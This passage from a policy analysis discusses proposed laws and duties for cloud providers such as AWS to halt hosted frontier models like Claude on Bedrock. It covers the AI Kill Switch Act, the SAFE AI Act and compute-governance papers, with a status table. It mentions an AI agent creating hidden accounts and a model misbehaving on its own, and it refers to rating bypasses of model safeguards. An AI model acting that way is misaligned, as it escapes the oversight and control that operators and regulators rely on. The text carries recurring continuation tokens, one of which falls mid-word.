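Three newer proposals would regulate frontier AI more broadly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

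The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the proposal most likely to affect models already in use. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, though most of its other measures would start only 18 months later. As with California's plan, lawmakers would need to make clear that a halting order can go to whichever company runs the servers.

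None of these three would override stronger state laws, but earlier drafts would. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws aimed specifically at AI model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy prepared a separate kill switch bill in September, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators doubted any of the bills then before them would advance.

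| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | Would it make AWS stop Claude on Bedrock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | The model's provider | Only if Anthropic can get AWS to act |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26 | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Businesses that build or use high-risk systems | No |
| June 2026 export order | Lifted | Anthropic | Not directly, but AWS took a legal risk if it refused |
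| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and operators of large clusters | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts in January 2027 | Large developers | No |
| California's November 2026 plan | Recommendations | Not settled | Depends on the final wording |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Large companies that run models and offer them to others | Very likely, after a covered incident |
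| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | AI companies | Depends on the final wording |

### Should clouds have a duty to stop models?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power. There are few such companies, frontier models need enormous amounts of their equipment, and the companies already know who is paying for it. The paper proposes four jobs for them: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, keeping records for regulators, verifying what customers claim about their activities, and sometimes enforcing the rules by cutting off customers.

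*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that developers keep control of access to their models and set up teams that can respond to an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act borrows the phrase "deployment corrections" for a range of responses, from slowing a model down to shutting it off.

These proposals complement each other for hosted models. A developer's response team is of little use on Bedrock if AWS doesn't have to respond to it, and AWS may not know a stop is needed unless the developer tells it.

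The most common objection to making cloud companies police their customers is privacy. The companies might have to read customers' prompts, and many customers chose Bedrock partly to keep their prompts away from outsiders. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can check a good deal from information they already have, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. That information can help spot a large training run, but it is much less useful for inference, since an agent creating hidden accounts can use as much computing power as one answering travellers.

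It seems better to separate a duty to stop a model from a duty to search for incidents. AWS can switch off a model at Anthropic's request without reading anyone's prompts. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly takes this approach, because it requires companies to report incidents they become aware of but doesn't order them to search for any. Its rule on preserving usage records could still create problems for customers with zero data retention. An order would come too late to preserve prompts the company had already discarded, so regulators might be tempted to restrict zero-retention arrangements.

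Others worry that if a handful of companies run nearly all the copies of the best models, a government that can command those companies can take away a tool that hospitals, newspapers and political opponents all use. The June order makes this worry hard to dismiss. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it while his department was fighting Anthropic in court, and Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism.

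The usual and partly persuasive reply is that governments already have such power, as events in June showed, and that a statute could at least define when they may use it. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives the order can appeal, so the airline would have no formal way to object. An order that expired automatically after a short time, unless a court extended it, would protect customers better than an appeal that takes weeks.

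Attackers could also target the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the extreme version of this claim in its title. Stolen credentials and sudden stops are as much a worry on ordinary clouds as on military networks. But AWS and Google can already turn off the models they run, so a duty to use that ability needn't give attackers a new way in. A remote switch that let Anthropic turn off its models on every cloud would create one, which is a reason to prefer having Anthropic make a fast phone call to AWS.

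A broad stopping power could also push some customers towards models that nobody can stop. Patience expects the June order to strengthen the case for open-weight models and local servers, especially in Europe, where companies now have to plan for an American order that arrives without notice. If many of the most careful customers moved, the law would have less control over the models people use. That seems a better argument for using the power rarely than for not having it.

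Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Amazon profits from Claude and also competes with it, so a law that let cloud providers decide when a competitor's model was dangerous would invite abuse. The developer isn't neutral either, because it loses sales whenever it stops a popular model.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having one party decide to stop a model and another carry out the decision. The company running the servers would have to act on a verified notice from the developer or an order from a regulator, and would have to explain in writing if it stopped a competitor's model without either. Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards, which could help define when a notice is justified. It rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it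 is to turn into an attack and how easily people can find it. The companies designed the scale for people getting around safeguards, so it would need extra criteria for a model that misbehaves on its own.

Such a law would have helped Larkfield that Saturday night, because Brannock would have needed someone on duty to receive the notice and switch off the model. Complying would probably cost cloud providers little, since they can already switch models off and AWS's terms already spare it from compensating most customers for a deliberate stop. Smaller hosts would find overnight staffing harder, so a revenue threshold like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act makes sense, though the smallest hosts' obligations would then still depend on their contracts.
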